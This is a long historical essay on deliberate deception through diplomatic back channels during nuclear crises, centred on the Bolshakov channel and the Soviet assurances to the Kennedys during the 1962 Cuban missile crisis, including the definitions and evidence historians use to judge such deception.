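# Deliberate deception through diplomatic back channels during nuclear crises

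## What is a diplomatic back channel, and what counts as deception through one?

A diplomatic back channel is a private line of communication between governments that bypasses their foreign ministries and embassies. A leader's trusted adviser might meet a foreign intelligence officer at home, or a journalist might pass a message between governments over lunch. Nuclear-armed governments have often relied on back channels during confrontations because they are fast and their use is easy to deny. Some have also used them to lie. In the best-known example, the Soviet government sent President John F. Kennedy false assurances about Cuba in 1962 through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for alerts about serious AI incidents, which either government could also use to send false messages.

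The principal is the leader or government for whom a message is sent. The messenger carries it, and may know less than the principal or claim more authority than he has. *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* (Pruitt, 2008) distinguishes direct back channels, where leaders or their official representatives talk to each other, from indirect ones, which run through go-betweens. Sometimes the go-betweens form a chain. In the 1980s and 1990s, messages between Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, and the British government passed through the moderate nationalist politician John Hume and then through officials of the Irish Republic. The public knew about some of these conversations, but not that together they linked Adams to the British government.

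Pruitt's definition covers only communication meant to help settle a conflict. That is reasonable for studying peace processes, but it would exclude channels that a government opens to mislead, so it seems better to leave purpose out of the definition.

### Embassies, hotlines and expert talks

An ambassador normally reports by cable to a foreign ministry, where specialists read the message, compare it with earlier ones and file it. A back channel bypasses this process, though sometimes only at one end. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, held years of private talks with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Burr (2007), in *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador*, notes that experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry knew about the talks while the US State Department did not. In February 1972 Kissinger briefed Dobrynin on what the American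 Secretary of State had and had not heard. The talks were therefore closer to ordinary diplomacy for Moscow than for Washington.

A hotline is an official, permanent link reserved for urgent messages between governments. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the first one on June 20, 1963, and it began work that August as a pair of connected teletype machines. According to the text that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, the United States held that the two sides should generally keep it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation. Both governments acknowledge a hotline and maintain their own end of it, so the receiver has good reason to believe that a message comes from the other government. But Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, warns that a dishonest government could still use one to deceive. Miller writes that during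 the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin complained over the hotline that President Lyndon Johnson's information about an Israeli halt in Syria was wrong. In Miller's reading, Johnson appeared at times to be either uninformed or dissembling. A receiver often cannot tell whether the sender of a false message is misinformed or lying.

Unofficial talks among experts are a separate category. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* uses "Track 2" for meetings of non-governmental experts and "Track 1.5" for meetings between such experts and officials. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that people often call both kinds "back channel" diplomacy, although neither carries official weight. That usage is too loose here, because a retired general at a Track 2 conference cannot make promises for his government, and so cannot break them or lie on its behalf. Wanis-St.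 John's *Back-Channel Negotiation* (2006) defines back-channel negotiation as secret but officially sanctioned, and says that secret Track 2 talks can become a back channel once the participants have authority to commit the party they represent.

### Why leaders use one in a nuclear crisis

The most obvious reason to use a back channel is speed. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to Miller, normal diplomatic channels sometimes delayed messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev by many hours. A back-channel messenger can be faster because he usually has direct access to the leader. Wanis-St. John found that back-channel negotiators tend to be closer to the top than their official counterparts and can explore more options without asking for new instructions.

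At home, a leader who openly talks to an enemy during a confrontation looks weak to opponents and unreliable to allies, and either group may try to stop the talks. Secrecy keeps both groups from interfering for a while. It also lets the leader keep sounding fierce in public, as Adams and his colleagues did while he was in secret contact with Britain.

Secrecy also makes it safer to make a tentative offer. Pruitt explains that both sides usually treat a back-channel proposal as non-binding, so the side that made it can withdraw it if the other responds without enthusiasm. If the talks become public, the leader can say that the report is garbled, the meeting was about something innocent, or the participants had no authority. Kissinger and Dobrynin used their meetings partly for what Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, calls "thinking out loud", which let Soviet leaders study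 American ideas before they faced a specific proposal.

Pruitt expects small, informal meetings to increase trust and empathy between the participants. These effects are a large part of the meetings' appeal for peacemaking, and they help a deceiver just as much.

### What the same features take away

Everything that makes the channel convenient removes a check that might have caught a falsehood.

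Back channels leave fewer written records because fewer people are in the room, and each note-taker has a stake in what he writes down. *Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing* (Usdin, 2018) recounts a lunch during the Cuban crisis between an American reporter and a Soviet intelligence officer, each of whom reported that the other had proposed the deal they discussed. Because there were no agreed minutes, neither government could hold the other to what its go-between had said.

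The loss of expert review is more disputed. Burr argues that Kissinger's refusal to discuss his talks with State Department specialists led him into mistakes, including an early commitment to leave submarine-launched missiles out of a proposed freeze on strategic weapons. Kissinger denies that he worked without support. He says that interagency groups generated most of the positions he took, and that the panel on arms control met more than fifty times in Nixon's first term. Both accounts may be right, since experts can prepare their own government's position without ever hearing the other side's reply. But they would need to hear the reply to catch a lie in it. Kissinger himself writes that the channel worked best while the bureaucracy did not know it existed, and officials who do not know about a conversation cannot point out false claims made in it.

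Finally, back channels lack the check of public commitment. Theorists of crisis bargaining generally hold that leaders must make threats in public because a private threat does not commit them to carrying it out. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) sets out this standard view in order to qualify it. The standard reasoning also applies to a private assurance, meaning a promise or statement of fact given in confidence to calm the other side. A leader who breaks his word in public may lose support at home, but if the assurance was secret, his citizens never heard it.

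### A test for deliberate deception

A false message counts as deliberate deception only if the principal knew it was false and meant the other side to believe it. This test is close to the traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which depends on what the speaker believed and intended and does not require the statement to be untrue. The political scientist John Mearsheimer uses a slightly broader definition in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), under which a person also lies if he only suspects that his statement is false.

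Under this test, a message can be a lie even if nobody believes it. Strictly speaking, though, a government that sent an unconvincing lie only tried to deceive, because "deceive" implies success.

The invented messages below all concern one question, whether a government has put missiles in its northern province.

| Kind of message | What the other side hears | What lies behind it | Deliberate deception? |
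|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "We have no missiles in the north." | The president sent them there last month. | Yes |
| Misleading half-truth | "We pulled a missile brigade out of the north on Monday." | It did leave. Two more arrived on Tuesday. | Yes |
| Concealment | "Let us discuss the fishing dispute." | The missiles are there, and nobody has asked. | No |
| Bluff | "Cross the river and we will fire them." | The president has already decided not to fire. | Yes, though of a kind rivals expect |
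| Sincere promise, later broken | "The missiles will be gone by spring." | The president meant it, and changed course in February. | No |
| Unauthorised message | "My president will trade the missiles for an end to your blockade." | The president has never heard of this offer. | Not by the president |
| Falsehood carried by an unwitting messenger | "He told me himself that the north is empty." | The president lied to his own envoy. | Yes, by the president |
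| Honest mistake | "No missile has left its base." | The president believes this. A local commander has moved two. | No |

Several of these verdicts are open to argument. Mearsheimer would call the half-truth a lie, because it arranges true facts to imply something the speaker knows is untrue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call it paltering rather than lying, because every word is accurate. The disagreement matters little for the test as long as "false" covers what the sender built the message to suggest as well as what it literally says. It may matter a good deal to the sender, who can point to the literal wording if caught. Mearsheimer also recognises spinning, where a speaker stresses convenient facts without assembling them into a false story. Spin falls outside the test, although he admits that the line is sometimes murky.

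Concealment is harder to classify. Mearsheimer counts it as deception but not as lying, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant deceives them at all. There is also a practical reason to treat it separately, since governments routinely hide military facts from rivals. The United States Studies Centre's *What lies beneath* reports that Mearsheimer concedes lying between governments would look relatively common if concealment and spin counted. A government goes beyond concealment when it answers a rival's direct question falsely.

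Mearsheimer counts bluffing as lying, though some people would excuse it. He compares it to haggling over a house, where buyer and seller both misstate the price at which they would walk away. Each knows the other is doing this, but still hopes to fool him. Bluffing also meets the test when a leader knows he won't carry out his threat. But a leader in a crisis may not have decided yet, in which case he doesn't know the threat is false, and the first part of the test isn't met.

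Whether a broken promise was deceptive when made depends on whether the principal intended to keep it. If he did but later changes his mind, and says nothing while the other side continues to rely on his word, his silence is deception by omission under the broadest definitions in the philosophical literature. Those definitions also cover a president who learns of his envoy's unauthorised offer and lets it stand, though in neither case was the original message a lie.

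The test for deception applies to the principal because the messenger may not know that he is delivering a deceptive message. Such an envoy is sincere, and close questioning would only confirm it. His record of honesty is very little evidence of the honesty of the president who briefed him. Deception is even harder to identify if the president later disowns the message, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether the envoy exceeded his instructions or the president abandoned him. Back channels appeal to leaders partly because they make that kind of denial possible.

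### What can prove it, and which cases come to light

To meet the test, a historian needs evidence of what the principal knew before the message was sent. The best evidence would be an order or briefing showing that he had received the true facts, together with an instruction to tell the other side something else. Such records occasionally turn up in archives, usually decades later. For the Kissinger-Dobrynin talks, the American and Russian governments cooperated on a volume of 380 documents, released in 2007, that lets readers compare both men's accounts of the same meeting. The accounts do not always match. In Kissinger's record of a tense conversation in September 1970, he warned that relations had reached a turning point and accused Moscow of "maximum deception" over a submarine base in Cuba. Neither phrase appears in Dobrynin's record. Burr finds it hard to believe that such a careful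 reporter left them out, and suspects that Kissinger may have wanted some tough language on paper for Nixon. For some other meetings, only Dobrynin's version exists.

Recordings and transcripts can settle disputes over what someone said, which helps because Kissinger concedes that the American transcripts of some telephone calls differ from Dobrynin's reports. They prove what a principal knew only if they capture him talking frankly to his own side. Memoirs can contain admissions, and Kissinger comes close to one when he writes that he and Dobrynin sometimes "presented arguments to serve the moment". But memoirists protect themselves, and the only person who could contradict them may be dead. Wanis-St. John gives an example from the Israeli-Palestinian talks of 1994 and 1995. The Israeli minister Yossi Beilin says that he told his foreign minister about a secret negotiation but did not tell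 Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, who was assassinated in November 1995 and so cannot confirm or dispute the account.

A lie enters the literature when something exposes it, and lies about missiles are unusually easy to expose because missiles are large and can be photographed. A false statement about intentions may leave no trace if the crisis ends quietly, and few people go back to investigate an assurance that seemed to work. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often such lies fail, and probably include too many lies about hardware. According to The Christian Science Monitor's review of *Why Leaders Lie*, Mearsheimer concedes that it is probably impossible to measure how often statesmen lie to one another. Gill and Spirling argue that scholars of diplomacy cannot even say which topics governments discuss in private and which in public. Without knowing that, researchers cannot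 use a list of exposed lies to estimate how often governments lie.

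## How was the Bolshakov channel used to mislead Kennedy in 1962?

Georgi Bolshakov was officially a press attaché at the Soviet embassy in Washington, but he was really a colonel in the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. From May 1961 he met about twice a month with Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who was attorney general and had no formal responsibility for foreign policy. According to Kukis (2016), in *An unseen dimension of RFK*, a mutual friend, the reporter Frank Holeman, introduced them and usually arranged their meetings. Kukis says Holeman worked for the New York Times, but according to The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017), he worked for the New York Daily News.

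### The channel in 1961

On the afternoon of 9 May, three weeks after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy and Bolshakov sat on a park bench near the Justice Department. Bolshakov later recalled Kennedy telling him that the people around Khrushchev might not mind "getting truthful firsthand information from you". The quotation appears in Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), an excerpt from an article by the biographer Evan Thomas. Thomas counts dozens of meetings between the two men over the next eighteen months.

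Bolshakov said that Robert Kennedy proposed the channel, while Kennedy thought Bolshakov had started it. Kukis, citing the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, calls it a Kremlin idea. Whoever started it could not have planned to use it to lie about the missiles, because Khrushchev did not decide to send them to Cuba until May 1962.

Robert Kennedy and Bolshakov met in Kennedy's office, walked along Constitution Avenue or went to a doughnut shop near the Mayflower Hotel. Kennedy often took no notes. He briefed the president orally when he thought a conversation was important, and the State Department learned of only some of the conversations. Frederick Kempe, who wrote a history of the 1961 Berlin crisis, explains in the Atlantic Council's *Thinking Global* that he could reconstruct the exchanges only imperfectly, from Soviet records, the recollections of people involved and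 an oral history he found unsatisfying. That oral history is probably the interview that Robert Kennedy (1964) recorded for the presidential library, part of which is still closed.

That spring, Robert Kennedy and Bolshakov mainly discussed the June summit in Vienna between President Kennedy and Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy hoped the summit would ease tensions, but it raised them. Khrushchev left believing that the president wanted to avoid a clash over Berlin, the divided city through which East Germans were leaving for the West. Robert Kennedy repeatedly told Bolshakov that the United States would fight for its position there. Bolshakov assured him that the message was getting through, but Robert Kennedy came to think that the Russians felt they could bully the president.

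Kempe finds that the meetings were most intense before Vienna, before the Berlin Wall went up in August, and during the October standoff between Soviet and American tanks at Checkpoint Charlie. Bolshakov often gets some of the credit for ending that standoff, but with so few notes, it is hard to say how much he deserves.

Kempe thinks the arrangement exposed the administration to Soviet manipulation from the start. Robert Kennedy was satisfied with it and believed that his brother and Khrushchev had developed some real trust despite their disagreements. As an example, he said in a record held by the JFK Library that the president withdrew American troops from Thailand within 24 hours of Khrushchev asking him to.

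### Kennedy's offer on the ships

By the summer of 1962, Kennedy was worrying about Berlin again. Llewellyn Thompson, the outgoing ambassador in Moscow, saw Khrushchev on 25 July and cabled Washington three times over the next few days to warn of a new Soviet campaign over the city. Around the end of the month, Kennedy met Bolshakov in the Oval Office, with Robert Kennedy present. According to Naftali (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, the president asked Moscow to set the Berlin issue aside for a while. In return, he offered to suspend American air reconnaissance of Soviet ships bound for Cuba.

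In a stronger version of this episode, the president told Bolshakov that he had already stopped inspecting the ships from the air. Naftali, relying on the Russian sources that he and Aleksandr Fursenko used for their 1997 history, *One Hell of a Gamble*, describes only a proposed trade. Soviet military records also make it unlikely that the flights stopped for long, if at all. Zakharov and Ivanov (1962), of the Soviet General Staff, reported that American aircraft systematically flew over Soviet ships that September. One aircraft crashed into the sea 150 metres from a ship. Khrushchev complained about such flights to the American ambassador, who replied, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, that some Soviet captains might be confusing normal identification procedures with harassment. If the president did say he had stopped the flights, either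 he misled Khrushchev or his orders did not last.

Even as a conditional offer, it would have been generous, because Kennedy was proposing to stop watching the shipping route that Khrushchev needed for the missiles. He did this without the advice of Thompson, his best expert on Khrushchev. The two men spent 36 minutes on 8 August discussing Soviet intentions, mostly over Berlin, but Naftali says that Thompson did not know about the meeting with Bolshakov and probably knew little or nothing about the channel.

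### What the Soviet side promised

The fullest account of the Soviet assurances is Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days: A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He describes sitting in the White House on 16 October as CIA officers explained aerial photographs of a missile site, and realising that what Moscow had told him was "one gigantic fabric of lies".

Robert Kennedy's book should be read with caution. It came out in 1969, after his death, and the president's adviser Theodore Sorensen edited it without credit. According to Awesome Stories, Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had deleted every reference to the secret deal over American missiles in Turkey. History News Network describes how the White House tapes contradict the popular account of the settlement that the book helped to spread, and Kukis writes that Robert Kennedy's purposeful deceptions make the record of the crisis less clear. None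 of this directly concerns the September assurances, but he had a motive to stress Soviet lying because the administration had spent the autumn telling Republican critics that the weapons in Cuba were harmless.

There are other records. On the night of 23 October, the day after the president revealed the missiles on television, Robert Kennedy went to see Dobrynin and listed the assurances he thought Moscow had broken. Both men wrote accounts of the conversation. Dobrynin sent his to Moscow as a coded cable, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), and Robert Kennedy's is at the JFK Library. Khrushchev also put one of his promises in a letter to the president, which Hershberg quotes in *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

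| Date in 1962 | What the Americans heard | Who carried it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | No ground-to-ground missiles or offensive weapons would go to Cuba. | Dobrynin, to Robert Kennedy | Robert Kennedy |
| September | Moscow would cause no trouble before the November elections to Congress. | Dobrynin, to Robert Kennedy and Sorensen | Dobrynin; JFK Library |
| 11 September | The Soviet Union had no need to move nuclear missiles to any other country, including Cuba. | TASS, the Soviet news agency, in public | Robert Kennedy |
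| 28 September | Khrushchev would do nothing about West Berlin until after the elections. | Khrushchev's letter to the president | Hershberg |
| September or early October | Under no circumstances would surface-to-surface missiles go to Cuba. | Bolshakov, to Robert Kennedy | Robert Kennedy |

Khrushchev's government had secretly decided in May to put missiles in Cuba, and it negotiated the details with Cuban leaders afterwards. All five assurances came after that decision. Historians usually date the arrival of the first ballistic missiles to about 8 September, so the TASS statement probably came a few days after they reached the island. An American U-2 spy plane photographed a launch site on 14 October.

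#### Dobrynin's assurance of 4 September

Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that Dobrynin said he had Khrushchev's instructions to promise that no ground-to-ground missiles would go to Cuba. According to Dobrynin's cable, however, Kennedy recalled a vaguer assurance that the weapons, including the missiles, were only for defense. Kennedy said he took this to mean fairly short-range missiles for defending Cuba and the approaches to it.

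Dobrynin's recollection in *Interview with Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin* (2012) is closer to the cable. He says Moscow had told its diplomats to answer any question about missiles by saying there were no offensive weapons in Cuba, and to add no details. He also says he reported Kennedy's complaints on 23 October without comment, so that Khrushchev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, could see how angry the Kennedys were. He had no obvious reason to weaken those complaints, and the cable was written much closer to the September conversation than the memoir was, so the cable's vaguer wording is more likely to be right.

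The two accounts also differ on whether the Kennedys believed Dobrynin. In the memoir, Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin that professions of friendship mean little given the military activity in the Caribbean. He then tells the president he is sceptical and suggests a public warning, which the president issues that afternoon. In the cable, Robert Kennedy says that the president accepted the assurance "with satisfaction". Robert Kennedy had something to gain from each version. In October he wanted Moscow to feel that it had betrayed a man who trusted it, and in the memoir he appears not to have been fooled. He may have been doubtful and his brother relieved, but neither account is good evidence of what they thought on 4 September.

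#### The promise about the elections

Congressional elections were due on 6 November, and Cuba was already a campaign issue. In the memoir, Dobrynin tells Robert Kennedy that Khrushchev likes the president, does not want to embarrass him, and will do nothing to disrupt relations before the vote. Both records of the 23 October meeting mention a similar message that reached the president through Sorensen. According to Dobrynin, Robert Kennedy said it had greatly impressed his brother.

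Khrushchev may have meant part of this sincerely. The deployment depended on secrecy, so he too had good reason to want a quiet autumn. But the Kennedys would naturally have taken the promise to mean that he was doing nothing they would consider a provocation, and he knew they would consider the deployment one.

Khrushchev was more specific in his letter of 28 September, telling Kennedy that he would put the German problem "on ice" until after the elections and then resume talks, apparently in the second half of November. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the same promise on West Berlin, along with his complaint that Kennedy had raised tensions by asking Congress for authority to call up reservists. Kennedy had asked in the summer for a pause over Berlin, and Khrushchev was now offering one.

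Khrushchev kept his word on Berlin, but his letter is still some of the best evidence of deliberate deception because of what Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Soviet leadership, later said about the policy behind it. On 4 November, Mikoyan told Fidel Castro and other Cuban leaders that Moscow had let the Americans know it wanted to settle Berlin soon in order to divert their attention from Cuba, and that it had no intention of resolving the Berlin question at that time. Hershberg, who quotes the conversation, interprets the Soviet messages of September and early October as part of this diversion.

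Mikoyan was trying to calm allies who were furious with Moscow for agreeing to remove the missiles, so he may have made the plan sound more coherent than it was. But he had no need to invent a deception, because his listeners already knew the secret it protected.

The diversion seems to have encouraged a fear that Kennedy already had. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, he called in Thompson and another former ambassador to Moscow, Charles Bohlen, to help shape his reply to Khrushchev. He assumed that the Soviets would start a new and more dangerous challenge in West Berlin after the elections. Thompson's warnings in July had suggested the same.

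#### The message Bolshakov brought

Bolshakov went home on leave in the summer of 1962, met Khrushchev, and returned to Washington with an oral message for the president. The usual story centres on this message, but there is little evidence for its wording.

Robert Kennedy writes in his memoir that "an important official in the Soviet Embassy", almost certainly Bolshakov, came back from Moscow with Khrushchev's personal assurance about surface-to-surface missiles. He places the visit in the same period as the TASS statement. According to an editor's note in the Wilson Center's archive, Bolshakov carried false reassurances over the summer and early autumn.

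Dobrynin confirms part of this in a second cable, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), sent on 5 November. He accepts that Khrushchev received Bolshakov and gave him an oral message, but does not repeat its contents. He says that Bolshakov saw Robert Kennedy immediately after returning and did not meet him again. Kennedy had promised to arrange for Bolshakov to give the message to the president in person, but never did.

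If Dobrynin is right, President Kennedy can only have heard Bolshakov's message second-hand, after a single meeting. Robert Kennedy is the main witness for the flat promise that no surface-to-surface missiles would go to Cuba. The better-documented assurances came through Dobrynin, TASS and Khrushchev's letter. Dobrynin's talks with Robert Kennedy, like his later talks with Kissinger, were a back channel only on the American side.

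### The argument over "offensive"

Dobrynin later argued that there had been a misunderstanding, at least at first. Soviet leaders thought of the missiles as defensive because they wanted them to deter an American attack on Cuba. The Americans asked about "offensive weapons", and as far as Dobrynin could remember, nobody directly asked him or Khrushchev whether there were nuclear missiles on the island. On this view, the Soviet answers were true as Moscow understood the term.

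The argument that the missiles were defensive might excuse some Soviet statements from the early summer, but it is much weaker after 4 September. Kennedy warned that day that he would not accept surface-to-surface missiles in Cuba, whatever Moscow called them. Soviet officials who went on saying "no offensive weapons" knew how he would understand the phrase. This was closer to paltering, or misleading someone with literally true statements, than to outright lying. The TASS statement was similarly evasive, since saying that the Soviet Union had no need to send missiles abroad did not rule out sending them.

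If Bolshakov said what Robert Kennedy reports, his message has no such defence, because the missiles were surface-to-surface by any definition. Even without that sentence, the evidence meets both parts of the test for deliberate deception. Khrushchev had initiated the deployment and knew about it throughout. Dobrynin's account of his instructions shows that Moscow had prepared an answer that would keep the Americans from learning of it, and Mikoyan described a deliberate effort to make them look elsewhere. Dobrynin conceded that there was "a certain kind of misleading".

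### What Dobrynin and Bolshakov knew

Dobrynin always maintained that he had been as ignorant as the Americans. He says in the interview that he knew weapons were going to Cuba but assumed they were the usual types, perhaps including missiles that could cover the sea between the island and Florida. Nobody told him about nuclear warheads or missiles that could reach much of the United States. During the crisis, Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, called him from New York to ask whether he knew anything. Dobrynin thought Zorin's position was even worse than his own, because Zorin had been publicly denying that the missiles were there.

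Dobrynin had a good reason to say he had not known about the missiles, since admitting that he had would have meant he had lied to people he would deal with for years. But Robert Kennedy also thought at the time that he had not known. On 23 October he asked Dobrynin whether his government had told him about the missiles. Dobrynin questioned why he should believe the American information and pointed out that the president had spoken of missile emplacements, not missiles. Kennedy took this to mean that Dobrynin did not know. When he said so, Dobrynin replied that his information was a matter for the Soviet government alone.

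Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, was probably an unwitting messenger, but it is less clear that anyone planned it that way. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, an American participant asked him whether he had known about the missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin said that he had not, and invited the questioner to ask Gromyko, who was sitting beside him. By Dobrynin's account, Gromyko was astonished, because he had always supposed that his ambassador knew everything. Dobrynin attributed this to governments forgetting to tell their ambassadors things. If so, routine secrecy was enough to give Khrushchev a messenger who believed what he was saying.

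It also deprived him of good advice. Dobrynin says he would have called the plan foolish, because no American government could tolerate nuclear missiles ninety miles from its shore and expect to win the next election. He adds that an ambassador who does not know about a danger may mislead his own government, because he interprets everything he hears on a false premise and bases his recommendations on it.

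There is less evidence about whether Bolshakov knew of the deployment. As a military intelligence officer, he belonged to the part of the Soviet state carrying it out, so he might conceivably have heard something that Dobrynin had not. But he was a junior figure working thousands of miles away, and it would be odd for Moscow to tell a press attaché what it kept from two ambassadors. The Kennedys seem to have believed that Khrushchev had used him. After the president's assassination, William Walton, an artist close to the family, visited Moscow and spoke frankly to Bolshakov about American politics. According to JFK Online, Walton told him that Robert Kennedy planned to stay on as attorney general through 1964 and then run for governor of Massachusetts. People do not usually share such things with a man they think knowingly lied to them, although Walton may simply have wanted the information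 to reach the Kremlin.

### What the private assurances added

Moscow also said in public most of what Soviet officials told the Kennedys in private about missiles. A private message could add Khrushchev's personal word, and Robert Kennedy said on 23 October that this had counted for a good deal. According to Dobrynin, he said the president had always trusted Khrushchev personally, and had staked his political fate on that trust by telling Americans that the weapons were defensive while Republicans said the opposite.

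He was reproaching a Soviet ambassador at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate how trusting the injured party had been. Even then, he mentioned Khrushchev's public and confidential statements together and did not say that the confidential ones had mattered more.

Other evidence suggests that the channel had a smaller effect, at least on the question of missiles. The administration kept watching Cuba through agents, refugees and U-2 flights. The president's intelligence advisers had independently concluded that Moscow would not put offensive weapons there, so he would probably have doubted the rumours of missiles even if no Soviet official had ever spoken to his brother Robert. In the memoir, shortly after the remark about lies, Robert Kennedy admits that "we had also fooled ourselves".

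The promise about the elections is a better candidate for something that only a private message could do. Khrushchev could hardly have announced that he was arranging his foreign policy to spare Kennedy embarrassment in the elections, because the announcement would have given the Republicans an issue to use against him. Made privately, the promise sounded considerate and gave Kennedy a reason to expect any trouble after 6 November, by which time Khrushchev hoped the missiles would be in place. Of the private assurances, this one probably did the most harm.

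### How the channel closed

On 5 November, the day before the elections, the Washington Post published a column by Joseph Alsop titled "The Soviet Plan for Deception". Alsop described Robert Kennedy's connection with Bolshakov, whom he did not name directly, and wrote that Moscow had used it to deceive the president about the missile bases. He mentioned that the go-between had met Khrushchev that summer and brought back an oral message.

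Dobrynin reported the column to Moscow the same day. He reasoned that some of the details must have come from Robert Kennedy, because nobody else in Washington knew them. Alsop was also a close friend of both brothers. Dobrynin thought it obvious that Kennedy had known about the column in advance and might have ordered it.

He was guessing, and he overlooked the president, who must have known much of the story too. But his guess is plausible. If Alsop was repeating what Robert Kennedy had told him, the column and the memoir come from the same witness, so the column does not independently confirm what Bolshakov said. The timing also suited the administration, because on the eve of a vote Alsop was blaming its failure to foresee the missiles on Soviet treachery.

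Bolshakov could no longer serve as a secret go-between after the Post described his role, and the Kennedys had already stopped relying on him. According to the editor's note on Dobrynin's cable, they had concluded that Khrushchev used him to mislead them. Robert Kennedy dealt with Dobrynin instead, although Dobrynin had given him much the same assurance in September.

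## Did back channels also mislead after the missiles were found?

President Kennedy learned about the missile sites on 16 October 1962 but did not reveal the discovery until the evening of 22 October. During those six days, Moscow was still hiding the missiles while Washington kept its photographs of them secret. The two governments continued to exchange false messages until Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. However, many of the false statements were mistakes, and Americans told some of the deliberate lies.

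### Gromyko at the White House

Gromyko's talk with the president on 18 October was a formal meeting, not a back channel. It lasted two hours and twenty minutes, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Thompson and Dobrynin also attended.

Gromyko, reading from a prepared text, said he had instructions to make clear that Soviet aid served only to defend Cuba and develop its economy. According to the JFK Library's *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (1962), he also stressed the word "defensive" when he described the weapons that Soviet specialists were teaching Cubans to use. Those weapons may have been defensive, because Soviet troops operated the ballistic missiles themselves. But he added that Moscow would never have agreed to any other kind of help, even though he knew about the missile deployment. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that he had made a similar false claim publicly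 at the UN General Assembly three weeks earlier.

Gromyko's lie fooled nobody, because Kennedy had already seen the photographs, but Kennedy's deception was more successful. He did more than conceal what he knew about the missiles. He told Gromyko that he presumed the Soviet weapons were defensive, and he read out part of his warning of 4 September. In *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko on 18 October 1962 meeting*, Gromyko (1962) told Moscow that the president took Soviet statements "on trust". By Gromyko's account, the passage Kennedy read included the claim that there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba. In *Telegram from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko to the CC CPSU*, Gromyko (1962) reported that Rusk took the same line when the two continued the conversation.

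Kennedy also said that the United States planned no blockade and had no intention of invading. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, he and his advisers had begun exploring a blockade that morning and had been discussing air strikes and a possible invasion since the 16th. He had not yet decided what to do, so these statements were not plainly false, but they gave Gromyko a misleading picture.

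Kennedy's deception convinced Gromyko. The historian Raymond Garthoff, in an introduction to Soviet documents that appeared alongside Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents*, quotes the assessment that Gromyko sent home on 19 October. Gromyko called the situation "completely satisfactory" and thought an American military adventure against Cuba almost inconceivable. He also cited Soviet intelligence, so Kennedy's words were not his only reason. His conclusion was still strange, because Kennedy had described the situation at their meeting as the most dangerous since the end of the war. The deception helped give Kennedy four more days to choose a response before Khrushchev learned that the missiles had been found.

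### An offer the president had not approved

On 23 October, the day after President Kennedy's broadcast, Robert Kennedy sent two journalists to see Bolshakov: Holeman, who had introduced him to Bolshakov in 1961, and Charles Bartlett, a syndicated columnist and close friend of the president. Bolshakov reported to Moscow that both had raised the idea of exchanging the Soviet missiles in Cuba for American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The Jupiters were nuclear missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. The agreement with Turkey provided for fifteen of them, according to Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

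The American Interest argues that the president had not authorised this. On 22 October he had rejected a suggestion from Rusk, insisting that he would negotiate over Turkey only after the Soviets agreed to leave Cuba. In a conversation the president secretly recorded on the evening of the 23rd, Robert Kennedy told him about the contacts with Bolshakov but did not mention any such offer. Robert Kennedy also met Dobrynin that night, and neither man's account of the meeting mentions the Jupiters.

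Robert Kennedy may have exceeded his brother's wishes. Or he may have explained the president's two-stage position correctly, and the journalists may have garbled it or Bolshakov may have misunderstood. Bolshakov did report a remark by Holeman that might have alluded to two stages. The editors at the University of Virginia Press warn that a careless remark in one of Robert Kennedy's private talks could cause serious misunderstanding, and they think Khrushchev's September letter already showed signs of one.

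The episode matters because it may have influenced Khrushchev. On 26 October he sent Kennedy a private letter suggesting that an American promise not to invade Cuba would be enough to settle the crisis. The next morning he publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters as well. According to The American Interest, Bolshakov's report probably played a major part in this change, together with a newspaper column in which Walter Lippmann proposed the same exchange. They would have given Khrushchev reason to think that Washington was ready to trade. But a public demand invited the Turkish government to denounce it, and in Washington it looked like an attempt to stall while Soviet crews finished the missile sites. That afternoon a missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, and pressure on Kennedy to attack increased.

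It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the two journalists. In November, Mikoyan told the Cubans that Soviet leaders "had not thought at all about the bases in Turkey" until Lippmann wrote about them. Mikoyan was keeping other secrets from the Cubans about the Jupiters, so he might also have hidden a secret source, but Lippmann's public column would have been enough to suggest the idea. Khrushchev also left Turkey out of his letter of the 26th, which would be odd if a report of meetings on the 23rd had impressed him. History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe* quotes tapes from 27 October on which Kennedy says he had expected the demand for a week, so he did not need a back channel to anticipate it.

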